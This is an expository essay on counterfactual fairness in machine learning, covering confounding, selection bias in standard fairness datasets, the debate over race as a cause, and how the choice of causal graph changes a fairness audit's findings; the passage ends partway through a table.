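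None of these sources includes parents' race, the only ancestor mentioned in the original paragraph on ancestral closure. The consequences differ between datasets. German Credit describes 1,000 bank customers in Germany in the 1970s, and researchers use it to study sex and age. An analyst who accepts that a customer's sex was close to random at birth does not need to know about the customer's parents, although the way the bank acquired its customers could still bias the analysis.

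COMPAS is the most worrying case, because race is its usual protected attribute. The file details charges, juvenile offences and prior convictions, but race may have affected all of these through policing, so they are poor candidates for adjustment. It omits the defendant's childhood neighbourhood and family income, either of which could be connected to both race and arrest.

Adult includes each person's native country, which helps a little with race and would help more with religion if the dataset recorded religion. UCI Machine Learning Repository's *Census-Income (KDD)* (2000) also lists the mother's and father's countries of birth, so an analyst studying race and income could compare people whose parents came from the same country. Such comparisons may not have enough overlap between racial groups, since people whose parents share a country of birth often share a race too.

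The law school data are the clearest case in which some of the missing information had been collected. LSAC asked entering students about their family's income when they were in high school and about each parent's education and occupation. It combined the five answers into an index with four levels, from lower-middle to upper, and could classify all but three of the students in the analysis. The 2017 law school model uses none of these variables, although they would have let a reader examine its assumption that race and grades share no cause.

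Including the index might not have changed the results much. Its correlation is 0.19 with LSAT scores and only 0.06 with passing the bar exam. A variable with a correlation of 0.19 with test scores can bias the estimated effect of race on those scores only slightly, unless it is very closely correlated with race. But the index is coarse, and everyone in the data had already reached law school. LSAC warns that family background may have had most of its effect earlier, since students from better-off families were more likely to choose law.

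### When the protected attribute is missing

Many organisations do not have reliable data even on A. In *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) give several reasons. European data protection law restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin and religion, American creditors often may not ask about race or sex, and some people decline to answer because they fear discrimination. Wang and colleagues note that counterfactual measures, such as the share of people whose prediction would change if their group were different, cannot be applied directly to incomplete data.

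This is because the three-step procedure for computing counterfactuals starts from the person's actual value of A. In the earlier test score example, a person who scores 5 has a counterfactual score of 3 if their A is 1, but 7 if it is 0. An auditor who does not know A cannot tell which of the two scores is correct.

Auditors often infer a missing attribute from other information, such as a name or address. Wang and colleagues warn that a poor proxy can lead an auditor to overestimate or underestimate bias. The danger is greater when the proxy is also a confounder. In the religion example, adjusting for region removes the whole 24-point gap in high incomes. If an auditor has no record of religion and infers it from each person's region, the gap between the inferred groups is 40 points, which is just the gap between the regions. The auditor can no longer adjust for region, since everyone in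 a region has the same inferred religion.

Tomar (2025), in *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?*, measured how missing labels affect a different kind of audit, which compares several methods for reducing group disparities and recommends the best. The experiment used four prediction tasks based on the American Community Survey and hid 20% to 100% of people's race and sex labels from the methods being compared. In some runs, smaller groups lost more of their labels than the largest group.

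Hiding labels changed the recommended method in 37.3% of comparisons, while rerunning the audit with complete labels and a different random seed changed it in 53.8%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, as Tomar acknowledges, because the reruns also drew different samples of people. But they do suggest that the recommendations were unstable even with complete labels.

This offers little reassurance to anyone auditing for counterfactual fairness. Tomar hid the labels only from the methods and kept the complete set to judge the results, which an organisation that never collected the labels cannot do. The audit also measured gaps between groups, which can be done without a counterfactual for each person.

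### The same problem one generation back

If a dataset recorded parents' race, an analyst could protect it alongside the person's own race, as the 2017 paper recommends. Fawkes and colleagues argue that this moves the confounding back a generation, because parents' race is correlated with the same social conditions one generation earlier. They ask when, if ever, the analyst could stop adding ancestors.

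The credit score example makes the argument concrete. There, family wealth was W = M + U_W, where M is the mother's race and U_W is independent of it. That independence is doubtful. Let N be the grandmother's race and G the grandparents' wealth, and suppose that

G = N + U_G

W = M + G + U_W

with M equal to N for 95% of people, as before. The true effect of the mother's race on family wealth is 1. But mothers with M = 1 also had richer parents, by 0.9 on average, so regressing W on M gives 1.9. Ignoring the mother's race produced an error of exactly 0.9 in the estimated effect of a person's own race, and the same error has reappeared a generation earlier. Adding the grandmother's race would remove it there, only for it to return with the great-grandparents if their wealth mattered in the same way.

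Sex does not lead to this regress, because it is assigned by chance for each child. A family's accumulated wealth goes to sons and daughters alike, or at least is not concentrated in families that have only sons. For race, there may be no generation at which the chain can start without a confounder, because going back far enough leads to slavery and segregation, institutions that fixed both people's racial status and their social position.

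The argument refutes the assumption that a person's race and their parents' race, taken together, share no cause with anything else. It is a smaller problem for an analyst who wants only the effect of a person's own race. Adjusting for family wealth is still enough if earlier generations affect the credit score only through that wealth and the person's own race. The analyst then needs a good measure of the family's circumstances at birth, which is hard to find, but doesn't need records of earlier generations.

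But this solution assumes that a person's race is distinct from their family's circumstances. Fawkes and colleagues suspect that the regress arises because the two are hard to separate, which leads to a dispute about what race is.

### Whether wealth and neighbourhood are part of race

In the credit score example, the gap between the groups is 1 point among people with the same family wealth and 1.9 points overall. Researchers disagree about whether family wealth is separate from race, and the answer partly determines which gap is the effect of race.

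The dispute began with a more basic doubt about whether race can be a cause at all. *Identifying Causes of Test Unfairness* (2026) contrasts two schools. One holds that something has well-defined effects only if people could in principle manipulate it. Nobody can assign a person a different race, so VanderWeele and Robinson proposed in 2014 that researchers study changes to socioeconomic status, education and other things that a policy could alter. The other school, which follows Pearl, requires only that a model yield a definite result when the analyst sets a variable to a new value. By this standard, the moon's gravity can be a cause of the tides even though nobody can move the moon.

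The moon example answers the objection about practical manipulation, but not the question of whether an analyst can change race and leave the rest of the model alone. Structural causal models assume modularity, which means that replacing one variable's equation does not alter the others. This makes sense for the moon and the sea because they are separate things. But if living in a certain neighbourhood is part of what it means to belong to a racial group, then race and neighbourhood are not separate, and a graph that gives each its own equation is misleading.

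Sen and Wasow responded in 2016 by describing race as a "bundle of sticks", a set of features such as dialect, neighbourhood and socioeconomic status, many of which researchers can study one at a time. An auditor who took this approach would ask whether a prediction would change if the applicant had grown up in a different neighbourhood. The auditor would then need to record the causes of neighbourhood instead of the causes of race. This question is often easier to answer, but the answers to several such questions do not necessarily add up to the effect of race as a whole.

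Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann have argued since 2020 that the usual causal graphs misrepresent categories such as sex and race. In their view, racial and nonracial features together make up the category of race. Leavitt discusses their example of a prosecutor who reads the files of two people arrested in Brownsville, a poor and largely Black neighbourhood of Brooklyn. The files are identical except that one person is Black and the other White. Holding the location fixed does not make the comparison fair, because the prosecutor would expect to see a Black arrestee there and would be surprised to see a White one. Kohler-Hausmann concluded in 2019 that discrimination cannot be defined as the effect of race in a counterfactual model. If that is right, counterfactual fairness rests on a mistake, whatever the dataset contains.

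*Modeling Discrimination with Causal Abstraction* (2025) reports one reply in defence of race as a cause, Weinberger's argument that race can be socially constructed without being made up of its signals. A society may create racial categories and attach names and neighbourhoods to them, but the names can still be separate from race and carry information about it. An experiment that varies the name on an application then reveals one path by which race affects employers. On this view, race and neighbourhood can appear in the same graph without violating modularity.

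Leavitt accepts that a racial category includes the features that typically go with it, but denies that this rules out causal analysis. Membership depends on real or presumed descent, so a White person arrested in Brownsville is atypical but still White. A researcher can therefore pair either race with any location, and can compare a Black arrestee in one place with a White arrestee in another. This gives a range of effects, from one where the nonracial features have the same distribution for both races to one where they differ as they do in society.

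With invented numbers, suppose prosecutors charge 60% of people arrested in Brownsville and 40% of people arrested on the Upper East Side, a rich and largely White neighbourhood, regardless of race. Suppose also that 80% of the Black arrestees and 20% of the White arrestees come from Brownsville. With location held equal, the effect of race is zero. With location allowed to differ, the charging rates are

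Black arrestees: 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40% = 56%

White arrestees: 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 40% = 44%

and the effect is 12 points. Both figures are causal, because both describe how the same prosecutors would respond to different files.

A study's conclusion can depend on whether other features are held equal or allowed to vary with the protected attribute. Leavitt reanalysed a 2024 experiment on whether Hispanic voters favour Hispanic candidates. The preference was indistinguishable from zero with all other features held equal, but clearly positive when the features associated with ethnicity could vary with it.

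I find no purely statistical way to choose between such figures, and Leavitt argues that there is none.

A researcher who thinks location is a legitimate ground for charging will want the first comparison, and one who thinks it is part of how prosecutors treat Black people differently will want the second.

Leavitt's defence is convincing for effects on decision-makers, but it does not fully justify counterfactual fairness. It concerns how one prosecutor responds to two different people, whereas counterfactual fairness compares one person with the same person under another race, so it still needs an account of which parts of that person's life would have been different.

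Ancestral closure depends on that account too. If family wealth is separate from a person's race and came before it, an analyst can adjust for wealth, and a predictor may use it unless someone decides to protect wealth too. If wealth is part of race, it is neither an ancestor nor a descendant of A, and a predictor that uses it is already using race. A lender's auditor who reports a 1-point effect of race is treating wealth as separate, and one who reports 1.9 points is moving towards treating it as part of race.

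## How selection into a dataset creates confounding

Sex at birth is close to random in most populations, so an analyst with records on everyone could estimate its effects by comparing men and women. But fairness datasets usually cover only a particular group, such as law students, borrowers, workers or defendants, and a person's sex often affects whether they are in that group. If other features also affect whether they are in it, sex can be confounded in the dataset even though it shares no cause with those features.

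Suppose 1,000 girls and 1,000 boys take the same school test. Sex has no effect on scores, and half of each group scores high. Some of the 2,000 later enrol at a law school, and the analyst has only the law school's records.

| Group | Test score | Population | Share who enrol | Number in the records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| women | high | 500 | 40% | 200 |
| women | low | 500 | 10% | 50 |
| men | high | 500 | 60% | 300 |
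| men | low | 500 | 40% | 200 |

In the records, 80% of the women and 60% of the men have high scores. An analyst who draws only an arrow from sex to score concludes that being female raises the chance of a high score by 20 points. The true effect is zero. The gap exists because low-scoring women rarely enrolled, so the women in the records are a more select group than the men.

Let S equal 1 for people in the dataset and 0 for everyone else. In the graph A → S ← X, S is a collider, and holding a collider fixed generally makes its causes statistically dependent. Any analysis of the dataset holds S fixed at 1, because the records contain nobody with S = 0.

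The same thing can happen when A affects entry only through X. Take the earlier equation X = 2A + U, with U equally likely to be 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4. Let X be a test score, and let A be 0 for people with a disability that lowers their score by two points and 1 for everyone else. Suppose a school admits anyone who scores at least 4. Disabled people get in only if U = 4, so they all score 4. Other people get in if U is 2, 3 or 4, and their average score is 5. The gap in the records is 1 point, half the true effect, because the admitted disabled students have a higher average U than the other admitted students.

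An analyst can draw selection as a two-headed arrow, just like a hidden common cause. Chen, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Latent Selection*, work out when this is legitimate. In their example, a car fails to start if its battery is flat or its starter is broken, and the two faults are unrelated among all cars. But among cars that failed to start, any car with a good battery must have a broken starter. A mechanic who sees only these cars can use a model that links the two faults to correctly predict what charging a battery will do.

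Chen and colleagues warn that this shortcut can give misleading results for interventions on variables that affect selection, which in fairness analysis usually include A. In the law school example, if the women in the records had been men, 80% of them would still have had high scores. But if all 1,000 women had been men from the start, different people would have enrolled, and only 60% of those enrolled would have had high scores.

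### When a standard model can be right

Fawkes and colleagues grant the usual assumptions for the whole population: sex shares no cause with other features, and all background variables are independent. Ignorability then holds in the population, for the reason given earlier. Some features may be blank. For example, people who never went to college have no college grades. I will call a model that makes the same assumptions about the people in the dataset a standard model. Fawkes and colleagues ask whether a standard model can have the right counterfactuals.

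Their Proposition 2 answers that it can if and only if ignorability also holds within the dataset:

X(a) is independent of A given S = 1, for every value a

A standard model always implies ignorability among the people it describes, so it cannot reproduce counterfactuals that violate ignorability. If the true counterfactuals satisfy ignorability, an analyst can construct a standard model by treating each person's X(0) and X(1) as background variables and letting A determine which one appears.

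The law school example fails this condition. If sex were set to male, 80% of the women in the records would have high scores, compared with 60% of the men. Any standard model that fits the records gives 60% for both groups.

Proposition 3 turns this into a condition on how people enter the dataset. Let S(a) indicate whether a person would be in the dataset if A were a. Ignorability holds within the dataset if and only if

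P(S(a) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a) = P(S(a′) = 1 | X = x, A = a) / P(S = 1 | A = a′)

for all a, a′ and x. Each side divides a person's chance of entry by the average chance in a group. A high-scoring woman has a 40% chance of enrolling, against an average of 25% for women, which gives 1.6. As a man she would have a 60% chance, against an average of 50% for men, which gives 1.2.

Fawkes and colleagues liken this condition to a scaled version of counterfactual fairness. Because of the scaling, it can hold even when entry is unfair. If 30% of high-scoring women and 20% of low-scoring women enrolled, and the rates for men were exactly double, 60% of each sex in the records would have high scores and the condition would hold. This could happen if women were half as likely to apply, whatever their score, and the school then admitted people on scores alone. The condition would generally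 fail if sex also affected scores, which is when an analyst most needs a causal model.

Anyone who uses a standard model therefore needs to argue that the dataset covers the whole population, that selection avoids these links (as random sampling does), or that the effects on entry cancel exactly. Exact cancellation violates faithfulness, the common assumption that variables are independent only where the graph implies it. Fawkes and colleagues find it hard to see how anyone could defend such a cancellation in a fairness problem.

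They conclude that none of these arguments works for the law school data, because grades and test scores affect who applies. Besides applying, a person had to be admitted, enrol and take part in the study to appear in the data. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) reports that the data cover around 23,000 of the roughly 40,000 students who entered law school in fall 1991.

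### A test using only group shares

Corollary 5 gives a way to prove that no standard model has the right counterfactuals. Since nobody's chance of entry can exceed 1, Proposition 3 implies that women with any given features x must satisfy

P(S = 1 | X = x, woman) ≤ P(S = 1 | woman) / P(S = 1 | man)

By Bayes' rule, the right-hand side equals

P(woman | S = 1) P(man) / [P(man | S = 1) P(woman)]

This threshold depends only on each sex's share of the dataset and of the population. If women with some set of features enter the dataset at a rate above the threshold, every standard model is wrong.

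Adult is 33% female, while the American population in 1994 was 50.9% female. The threshold is therefore

0.33 × 0.491 / (0.67 × 0.509) = 0.475

Fawkes and colleagues give 0.475 in their table and 0.477 in the text, but the difference does not affect the result. A woman who meets Adult's conditions on age, working hours and income enters the dataset with probability 1. For Proposition 3 to hold, her chance of entry as a man would have to be 1/0.475, or more than 200%, which is impossible.

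Eligible women enter Adult with certainty only if the people surveyed count as the population. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) report in *Retiring Adult* that the underlying survey covered about 60,000 households, so most eligible women in the country had no chance of appearing. The argument still works for the surveyed population because the survey was designed to be representative, and its sex shares should be close to the national ones. When Ding and colleagues applied almost the same eligibility rule to the survey records, they obtained 49,531 people, compared with 48,842 in Adult, so nearly every eligible respondent is in the file.

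The other two datasets do not clearly fail the test:

| Dataset | Share of women | Threshold | Known group of women above it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 33% | 0.475 | yes |
| Law school | 43.8% | 0.753 or 0.789 | no |
| German Credit | 31% | 0.421 | no |

For the law school data, Fawkes and colleagues report 0.753 in their table but calculate 0.789 in an appendix, where they assume women are 49.7% of the American population. Using 50.9%, as they do for Adult, gives 0.752. Only about 58% of entering students took part in the study, so even a woman certain to enter law school probably had less than a 75% chance of being in the file. An analyst who treated participation as random could ignore it, but would still need to know what share of women with particular grades entered law school. That share can't be calculated from the file, because it contains only people who entered.

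The German Credit threshold is unreliable. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* explains that the popular version gives single men the same code as women who are married, separated or divorced, so nobody can recover a customer's sex. The records also date from 1973 to 1975, whereas the threshold uses the German population of 1994.

Passing the test is not evidence that a standard model is right. In the law school example, women make up half the population and a third of the records, which gives a threshold of 0.5. No group of women enrols at a rate above 40%, so the example passes the test, but a standard model's estimate of the effect of sex is still off by 20 points.

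### What a predictor built on the wrong model guarantees

Suppose a designer fits a standard model to the selected data anyway and builds a predictor that is counterfactually fair according to that model. By Proposition 6, the predictor satisfies demographic parity in the selected data. Fawkes and colleagues argue that this is the only guarantee the designer has when no standard model is right.

The guarantee can hide unfairness. In the law school example, a designer might base each prediction on the score the person would have had as a man. The standard model implies that 60% of the women would have had high scores as men, although 80% actually have them. If the designer also assumes that being male never raises a score, the predictor treats a quarter of the high-scoring women as low scorers. Then 60% of each sex receives a high prediction, so parity holds. But sex in fact has no effect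 on scores, so each woman who was marked down would have received a high prediction as a man.

Using the scores unaltered would have been counterfactually fair, even though 80% of the women and 60% of the men would have received high predictions. By Corollary 7, which generalises this, every truly fair predictor satisfies parity in the dataset if and only if ignorability holds there.

Fawkes and colleagues also consider whether the standard model's counterfactuals might have another useful meaning. The counterfactuals might describe people who would be in the dataset whatever their sex, but nobody can tell who those people are. Or they might describe a change of sex at the moment of selection. In that case, grades earned earlier should stay the same, and the analyst could simply change the recorded sex.

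*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (2020) develops this idea of timing for decisions such as police decisions. It places the change in race after a person has entered the sample, so ignorability has to hold only among people already in the sample, given their recorded features. This makes some studies of discrimination possible, but the effect leaves out any discrimination in how people entered the sample.

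That omission can hide a serious disparity. Suppose police encounter 1,000 white and 1,000 Black civilians who behave alike, stop 100 of the white civilians and 200 of the Black civilians, and use force against 10% of those stopped in each group. The stop records show the same rate of force for both groups, although twice as many Black civilians experienced force. Zhao, Keele and colleagues (2020), in *A note on post-treatment selection in studying racial discrimination in policing*, reanalysed data of this kind and found that analyses that ignore selection may severely underestimate the disparity in police violence. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) addresses the same problem in New York City's stop records and tests how much the results depend on uncertain assumptions.

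### The applicant with a disability

Selection also explains why Fawkes and colleagues worry about a law school applicant who does well despite a severe disability. If the disability halves the time they can study, then they would probably have outperformed most other applicants if they had not been disabled. But a standard model fitted to applicants implies that they would have been average.

In the example of the two-point disability, a disabled student who scored 4 has U = 4 and would have scored 6, the highest possible score, without the disability. A standard model instead takes the counterfactual scores from the non-disabled students in the records, whose average score is 5.

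By Silva's monotonicity argument, described earlier, a disabled applicant should rank at least as high as a non-disabled applicant with the same actual score. This holds here even under the wrong model, which predicts that the disabled student would score 5 on average without the disability, compared with 4 for a non-disabled student with the same actual score. But the objection compares the disabled applicant with all the others, so the argument doesn't fully answer it. The standard model gives the disabled applicant some credit for the disability, but still places them in the middle of the class instead of at the top.

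Silva largely agrees with the paper about selection. He calls it extremely important and thinks the paper should have gone further, because predictions also get worse when selection changes between the training data and the people a system is later used on. But he again objects to the claim that counterfactual fairness requires closure.

Selection undermines the usual practice of fitting standard models. A designer could easily think this practice is safe when the protected attribute is sex, because sex is nearly random at birth. Selection does not undermine the criterion itself, because truly fair predictors still exist when every standard model is wrong, as Corollary 7 presupposes.

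Recording or protecting every ancestor of sex would not solve the problem, which arises from what sex affects. Information about how people entered the dataset would help more. If the analyst knew the enrolment rates in the law school example, they could weight each person by one divided by the rate for their sex and score. The 200 high-scoring women would count as 200/0.4 = 500 and the 50 low-scoring women as 50/0.1 = 500. Weighting the other groups in the same way would restore the original population. Weighting cannot restore people who had no chance of entering the dataset, such as those without paid work in Adult.

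### Matching a group measure to the kind of selection

Truly fair predictors need not satisfy demographic parity in selected data, so an auditor might look for another measure that they do satisfy. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, argue that the right measure depends on how the data were distorted. Besides demographic parity, they consider equalized odds and calibration. Equalized odds requires predictions to have the same distribution in each group among people with the same outcome. Calibration requires the outcome rate to be the same in each group among people with the same prediction.

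| Source of distortion | Example | Matching measure |
|---|---|---|
| A affects how the outcome is recorded | race affects which crimes police detect | demographic parity |
| A and the outcome affect entry | income and illness affect who has lab tests | equalized odds |
| A and the predictors affect entry | race and financial records affect who uses a bank | calibration |

The law school example belongs in the last row. Suppose 90% of high scorers and 50% of low scorers pass their first year, regardless of sex, and a predictor forecasts a pass for everyone with a high score. This predictor is counterfactually fair. It fails demographic parity because it forecasts a pass for 80% of the women and 60% of the men, so an auditor who checked only parity would wrongly reject it. It also fails equalized odds, because it forecasts a pass for 88% of the women who passed but only 73% of the men who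 passed. But it is calibrated, since a high score means a 90% pass rate for both sexes and a low score means 50%.

This pattern arises because selection (S) links sex (A) to passing (Y) through the path A → S ← X → Y, and holding the score (X) fixed blocks that path. If the outcome Y, rather than the score, affected entry into the dataset, the path from sex to the score would run through the outcome. The auditor would then need to hold the outcome fixed, as equalized odds does.

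Anthis and Veitch prove these equivalences under strong assumptions. They assume that A shares no cause with the features or the outcome, which is the no-shared-cause version of closure. They also assume that the association between A and the outcome is "purely spurious", meaning that once A is known, only features that A does not affect carry information about the outcome. Finally, they assume faithfulness.

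Even with these assumptions, the calibration result holds only if the predictor retains the relevant information. Giving every student the same prediction is counterfactually fair, but it is not calibrated, because 82% of the women and 74% of the men pass.

Faithfulness is also harder to defend for a tuned predictor. Exact cancellation rarely happens by chance, but a designer may create it by adjusting a predictor until it satisfies parity. The equivalences are therefore more useful for detecting unfairness than for removing it, although Anthis and Veitch propose them for both.

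They tested the correspondence on the Adult dataset, using an invented protected attribute and artificially adding each kind of distortion. The gap on the matching measure never exceeded 0.4 percentage points, while gaps on the other measures ranged from 8 to 82 points. On undistorted data, their fair predictor was slightly more accurate than an ordinary one in two of the three cases and about equally accurate in the third. Since they built the data to fit the theory, these results do not show how often real datasets meet its assumptions.

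*How to be fair?* (2024) gives a formula for selection that depends only on A and the outcome. In the selected data, the odds of a positive outcome at any given x equal the true odds multiplied by

δₐ = P(S = 1 | Y = 1, A = a) / P(S = 1 | Y = 0, A = a)

Suppose 80% of borrowers with certain finances repay their loans, regardless of group, so the odds of repayment are 4 to 1. If a dataset includes all of one group's records but is missing half of the other group's repaid loans, the second group's odds fall to 2 to 1 and its apparent repayment rate to 67%. An analyst who knew δₐ for each group could correct this by dividing the group's observed odds by δₐ.

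### Choosing the population

Whether a dataset is a selected sample depends on the population of interest. In *The Fragility of Fairness*, Fawkes, Andrews and colleagues (2024) reviewed common fairness datasets against the decisions people would use them for and reported selection bias in 85% of them. They excluded the Adult dataset because no real decision depends on its prediction task. They also note that a protected attribute almost always affects who is in such a dataset, which makes ordinary causal graphs unreliable for counterfactual analysis.

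Their review recommends choosing a reference population explicitly and gives the example of a firm that women know not to apply to. The firm's hiring may look fair among applicants because its reputation has already kept many women from applying. People who apply for similar jobs elsewhere would be a better reference population, but the firm's records do not include them.

The same issue arises in the Berkeley admissions data. In *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*, Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) allow for hidden causes of both an applicant's choice of department and the admission decision, but they state in a footnote that they do not address possible selection. In fall 1973, 8,442 men and 4,321 women applied. If women applied only when they were especially well qualified, equal admission rates within a department could hide discrimination against them, because without discrimination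 they would have been admitted more often than the men.

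## How the assumed causal graph changes an audit's finding

When one group fares worse than another, an auditor wants to know how much of the gap the protected attribute A causes. Two auditors with the same records can give opposite answers if one assumes A affects a variable and the other assumes the variable differs between the groups for other reasons.

The standard fairness model, Plečko and Bareinboim's template for causal graphs, makes this choice explicit. The analyst classifies every variable except A and the outcome Y as either a confounder (Z), which A does not affect, or a mediator (X), which A may affect. A and Z may each affect X and Y, X may affect Y, and a two-headed arrow joins A to Z. In the COMPAS records, for example, age and sex are confounders, while juvenile offences, prior offences and the degree of the charge are mediators.

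This saves a lot of work because the analyst does not have to decide how age affects sex or how one kind of offence affects another. But the template allows no other hidden common causes, and it requires each variable to belong to exactly one group. Plečko and Bareinboim give zip code as an example of a confounder, although race may have influenced where an adult now lives.

### Splitting a disparity into three parts

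Let Y(a) be the outcome with A set to a, and let Y(1, X(0)) be the outcome with A set to 1 while the mediators keep the values they would have had with A set to 0. For a yes-or-no outcome, the raw gap between the groups is

gap = P(Y = 1 | A = 1) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0)

and it is the sum of three parts:

direct effect = P(Y(1, X(0)) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)

indirect effect = P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(1, X(0)) = 1)

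spurious effect = gap − [P(Y(1) = 1) − P(Y(0) = 1)]

The direct effect is what would happen if a lender saw a different religion on an otherwise unchanged application. The indirect effect comes from what religion does to the rest of the application, such as income. The spurious effect is whatever remains of the gap after subtracting the total effect of A. (Plečko and Bareinboim write the indirect effect with the opposite sign and subtract it.)

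Under the template, the recorded data determine all three:

direct effect = Σ [P(Y = 1 | A = 1, z, x) − P(Y = 1 | A = 0, z, x)] P(x | A = 0, z) P(z)

indirect effect = Σ P(Y = 1 | A = 1, z, x) [P(x | A = 1, z) − P(x | A = 0, z)] P(z)

where both sums run over all values of z and x.

Return to the invented country where region of birth affects religion and income. Half the population comes from the north (Z = 1), and A equals 1 for 80% of northerners and 20% of southerners. Suppose now that religion also affects income, and that a lender takes account of both:

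X = 1 (high income) with probability 0.2 + 0.4Z + 0.1A

Y = 1 (approval) with probability 0.1 + 0.5X + 0.1A

The lender approves 51% of people with A = 1 and 24% of people with A = 0, a gap of 27 points.

| Part | Route | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| direct | religion → approval | 0.1 | 10 |
| indirect | religion → income → approval | 0.1 × 0.5 | 5 |
| spurious | religion ↔ region → income → approval | 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.5 | 12 |

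The 0.6 in the last row is the difference between the two groups' shares of people born in the north. Multiplication works here because no variable changes another's effect.

An average can hide effects that vary between people. Plečko and Bareinboim describe a start-up that is 20 percentage points less likely to hire women than men among younger applicants, and the reverse among older ones. Half the applicants are young, so the direct effect over all applicants is zero. Among the women, it is between 3 and 4 points because they are younger on average. An auditor who reported only the overall figure would clear a firm that uses gender in every decision.

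### What happens when A has no causes

Many fairness graphs have no arrows into A and no two-headed arrows touching it. Such a graph implies ignorability, so P(Y(a) = 1) equals P(Y = 1 | A = a). The total effect then equals the observed gap, and the spurious effect is zero regardless of the data.

In the lending example, an auditor who draws such a graph still has to explain why the two religious groups come from different regions, and the only explanation left is that religion affects where people are born. Region then becomes a mediator, and its 12 points count toward the indirect effect, which rises from 5 to 17.

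An audit can also wrongly attribute part of the gap to the direct effect. Suppose the lender also adds 20 points to northerners' chance of approval, which widens the gap to 39 points. An auditor with no record of region compares people of different religions who have the same income, but those with A = 1 are much more likely to be northerners. Some of the lender's preference for northerners therefore looks like a preference for their religion.

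| What the lender uses | Auditor's assumption | Direct | Indirect | Spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| income, religion | region is a confounder | 10 | 5 | 12 |
| income, religion | A has no causes | 10 | 17 | 0 |
| income, religion, region | region is a confounder | 10 | 5 | 24 |
| income, religion, region | A has no causes, region unrecorded | 20 | 19 | 0 |

In the last row the auditor accuses the lender of giving religion twice the weight it really has.

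The law school graph of Kusner and colleagues has this form, so every racial difference in grades and test scores counts as an effect of race. In Rho and colleagues' COMPAS graph, at the other extreme, the whole racial gap in scores is spurious. Independence tests like those on Adult and COMPAS can expose a false graph of the first kind only by using variables that A cannot affect, such as age when A is race.

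### Whether an inherited disparity counts as discrimination

"Spurious" is a technical term here. The 12 points still affect the people who do not get loans, and whether those points amount to discrimination is disputed.

American law has two relevant doctrines. The test for disparate treatment is whether a similarly situated person outside the group would have fared differently, which Plečko and Bareinboim match to the direct effect. Disparate impact covers neutral practices that disadvantage a group, except those that serve a business necessity, and they match it to both the indirect and the spurious effect. They also call an outcome "totally fair" if none of the three routes links A and Y, and "causal-fair" if the direct and indirect routes are absent, even if the spurious route remains. The 12 points would be acceptable under the second standard.

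One argument for counting spurious effects is that a plaintiff in a disparate impact case has to connect the lender's practice to the disparity, but doesn't have to show that religion affects income. Lending on income produces the 12 spurious points in the same way as the 5 indirect ones. Ignoring spurious effects also leaves a loophole, because a predictor can then use the mother's race. The shared cause may itself be earlier mistreatment of the same group, as when a bank refused an applicant's grandparents a mortgage because of their race.

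On the other hand, changing an applicant's religion would not recover any of the 12 points, because southerners of both religions lose them equally. If the lender compensated by approving more people with A = 0, it would help northerners of that religion, whom the regional difference never harmed, and do nothing for southerners with A = 1. Some confounding also seems unobjectionable. If one racial group is younger than another and young people reoffend more often, few would call the resulting difference in reoffending rates racial discrimination.

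These arguments are about different confounders more than about spurious effects in general. The case for counting an inherited disparity is strong when the shared cause is past discrimination and weak when it is a difference in age. An auditor can show this difference only by reporting the spurious part of the disparity separately for each confounder. That is impossible with a graph in which A has no causes, because there is no spurious part to divide.

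### One audit, several graphs

Nagesh, Khatibi and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Path-Specific Fairness Across Causal Discovery Algorithms*, compared causal graphs for the records of 299 heart failure patients, with sex as the protected attribute and death as the outcome. They drew one graph with a medical expert and obtained others from four causal discovery algorithms, which infer arrows from patterns in the data. The expert's graph linked 27 pairs of variables. Even the most successful algorithm found only 10 of these links, and it added 3 that were not in the expert's graph.

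Nagesh and colleagues then split the effect of sex on death under two of the graphs, the expert's and one produced by FCI, an algorithm that allows for hidden common causes.

| Part | Expert's graph | FCI graph |
|---|---|---|
| direct effect | −6.88% | +3.17% |
| indirect effect | −4.48% | +5.03% |

Both signs reversed, but this could easily be due to chance, because the standard deviations under the expert's graph exceeded 39 percentage points. The change in how the graphs classify variables is more informative. Every variable that had contributed to the indirect effect moved to the spurious effect, except ejection fraction, the share of the heart's blood pumped out with each beat. This probably happened because FCI found only 11 links among the 13 variables, so few paths led out of sex. The result implies that sex does not affect whether a patient smokes, which is hard to believe. The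 expert's graph is not a reliable standard either, because it rests on one person's judgement and some published research, and it contains cycles, which the method does not permit.

A much smaller change can reverse an audit's finding. *Causal Evidentiary Governance for High-Risk Machine Learning Systems* (Kareem and Çeliktaş, 2026) proposes that lenders publish a causal graph in advance and mark each path as allowed or disallowed. Its Causal Harm Rate is the share of people whose decision changes when A changes along the disallowed paths only, with the allowed mediators kept at their recorded values. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated 10,000 credit applicants, matched to summary statistics from the Palestine Monetary Authority, and built in direct discrimination against women. A classifier trained on these data approved 45.0% of men and 16.3% of women.

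| Graph used in the audit | Causal Harm Rate |
|---|---|
| correct graph | 0.430 |
| arrow from gender to the decision omitted | 0.012 |
| one false arrow added | 0.445 |

With a compliance threshold of 0.05, omitting one arrow from the causal graph changes the result from a clear failure to a pass. The resulting figure of 0.012 is the same as for simulated data with no gender bias.

This drop follows almost automatically from the definition, because the score counts changes along disallowed paths and the auditor has deleted the one that carried the discrimination. The added arrow did little harm because a graph's assumptions lie in its missing arrows. This is a practical concern because the lender writes the graph. Publishing it in advance stops the lender from changing it after a complaint, but a lender that omits the arrow that would reveal discrimination from the start will still pass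 every audit.

### Averaging over graphs or preparing for the worst

An auditor who is unsure which graph is right can run the audit under many. Valério and colleagues resample the data repeatedly, run a discovery algorithm on each sample, and list every graph compatible with the results. The auditor can require some variables to come before others or forbid particular arrows. They then fit equations to each graph, compute everyone's counterfactual features, and record how many predictions switch. The positive switch rate is the share of people with a negative prediction who would get a positive one if A changed.

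In a simulation with one protected attribute and two features, they audited the same classifier under different constraints.

| Constraint on the graphs | Positive switch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
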